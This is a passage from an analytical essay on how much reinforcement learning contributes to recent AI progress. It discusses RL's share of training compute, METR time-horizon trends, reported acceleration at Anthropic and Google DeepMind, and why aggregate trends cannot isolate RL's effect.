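This could make RL a better investment than it appeared from o1's charts. If an agent can apply what it learns from hour-long tasks to day-long ones, its developer doesn't have to pay for day-long rollouts throughout training. Tillman expects extrapolation to longer tasks to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Software with good tests should have the same advantage, but a design whose flaws appear months later would not.

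It also makes scores harder to interpret. An agent may score higher because an evaluator let it run ten times as long, and outsiders can't tell whether runs of that length were normal in its training. Two evaluators could test the same model with different budgets and reach opposite conclusions about whether the latest round of RL worked.

### RL's share of training compute

The cost argument depends on how much of the training budget already goes to RL, and few companies have published that figure. DeepSeek-R1's RL used an estimated 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, while Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute than its pretraining. Ord cites a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 that suggests RL compute had roughly caught up with pretraining compute. In November 2025 he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

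No comparable estimate seems to be public for the leading models of late 2026. At least one outside organisation, METR, has seen relevant data. It examined Anthropic's research over eleven weeks, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its statement that it had access to metrics on pretraining, RL and the training compute in each domain. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

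RL's share of training compute matters because a company can raise RL compute very quickly while that share is small. If a company's total training compute grows fourfold each year and it raises RL's share from 1% to 40% in one year, its RL compute grows 160-fold that year. If the share then stays at 40%, RL compute grows only fourfold the next year. At 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, the first year would add 33 points and the second 9.

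The biggest companies can now increase their compute spending roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This spending also covers serving users, and a dollar buys more computation as chips improve, so RL compute may grow at a different rate.

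Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. RL uses inference to generate rollouts, so this growth should reduce the cost of RL as well as the cost of longer reasoning. If the 4.6-fold annual growth continued, agentic inference capacity would grow about 100-fold in three years and 10,000-fold in six.

### Longer software tasks

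METR's time horizons, the most widely cited measure of agents' progress, don't show the slowdown we might expect if RL had produced much of the recent progress and then become too expensive to increase. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

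METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, run the model on the tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate against human time. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

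The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than the 89-day estimate and faster than the 131-day one, but the task sets differ, so the figures don't establish a slowdown or a speed-up.

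Long tasks also make the horizon uncertain. In the January set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same factor applied to the 27-hour horizon, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The estimated growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimated horizons.

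Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Models had passed the easier range by early 2025. If horizons have kept doubling as quickly since then, the underlying ability has probably grown faster than before.

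The prediction that more compute would soon stop adding much ability has not held up well. Horizons have lengthened faster than Anthropic's spending has grown. But this doesn't refute the square-root rule, because RL wasn't the only thing that improved. The evaluators choose a harness for each model and check that it had a large enough token budget, so the trend includes gains from longer thinking and better tools.

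A change of evaluation software can affect METR's results. When METR moved its original tasks to a new evaluation system, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these shifts are within the range of chance, but two of the five models scored significantly better in the old system. Differences of this size are small compared with a tenfold rise in horizons, but large enough to distort comparisons between neighbouring releases.

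### The pace inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's study of Anthropic included unreleased models and used an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

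Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, although outsiders can't inspect most of those scores.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up, not of all progress, to AI assistance. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which is 38% of the new rate. The estimate doesn't divide the rest among RL, pretraining and other causes.

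AI assistance and RL also overlap. If Claude helps Anthropic write better graders or stabilise a long training run, the benefit reaches users through RL even though AI assistance caused it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example because RL worked, rather than from greater research effort. The less someone thinks AI has contributed to research, the more of the acceleration they need to explain this way.

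Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, but apparently didn't say how much of the compute went to RL.

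The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may concern different periods or measures. Still, even one company's accounts can be hard to reconcile, so a company's general explanation of its progress is weak evidence of what caused it.

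### From benchmarks to a company's own work

These trends are steepest on the tasks that suit RL best. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, and companies have deliberately targeted them. A fourth measure, in which models solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

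METR's November tests included work that is harder to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern if RL had driven much of the progress in coding, but pretraining on more code, or better tools for running it, would also produce it.

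Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and struggled to identify the main findings.

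If two models with the same index can be 17 points apart on real work, the index could rise by several points without an equal improvement in usefulness. But a single set of tests can't show how quickly models are improving at real work. Models could be far below an employee's standard and still be approaching it quickly.

Data from inside AI companies provide some evidence about the rate of progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete in OpenAI's and Google's own work with estimates that convert benchmark scores into METR horizons. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the estimates predicted. Employees choose which tasks to give an agent, so internal figures partly reflect their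 habits, but habits alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Why a trend cannot isolate RL

When several causes grow together, a trend only reveals their combined effect. Suppose a model's ability is

ability = *a* × log₁₀ P + *b* × log₁₀ R

where P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute, and *a* and *b* are the gains from a tenfold increase in each. If both grow fourfold a year, ability rises by 0.6 × (*a* + *b*) each year. Data from a hundred releases would give a precise value for *a* + *b* but couldn't distinguish a world in which RL does all the work from one in which it does none.

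The same difficulty affects models of METR's trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the horizon as a product of training compute and better algorithms, and assumes that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. Compute and horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The model implies that horizons would grow more slowly if compute did, but it uses total training compute, so it makes no separate prediction for RL.

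Companies don't separate the causes either. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the result of years of research and large bets on pretraining, RL and alignment. That is probably accurate, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the next tenfold increase in RL compute would be worth the money.

The causes are easier to separate when one changes much faster than the rest, as RL compute did from late 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress on software tasks if companies greatly scaled up RL and got their large training runs to work. In that case, the horizon might have reached 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours.

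Time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster but there was no very large jump. This is some evidence that the early, cheap increases in RL compute brought only moderate gains. However, models also began to use much longer reasoning in the same period, so the faster trend includes gains from that as well as from RL compute.
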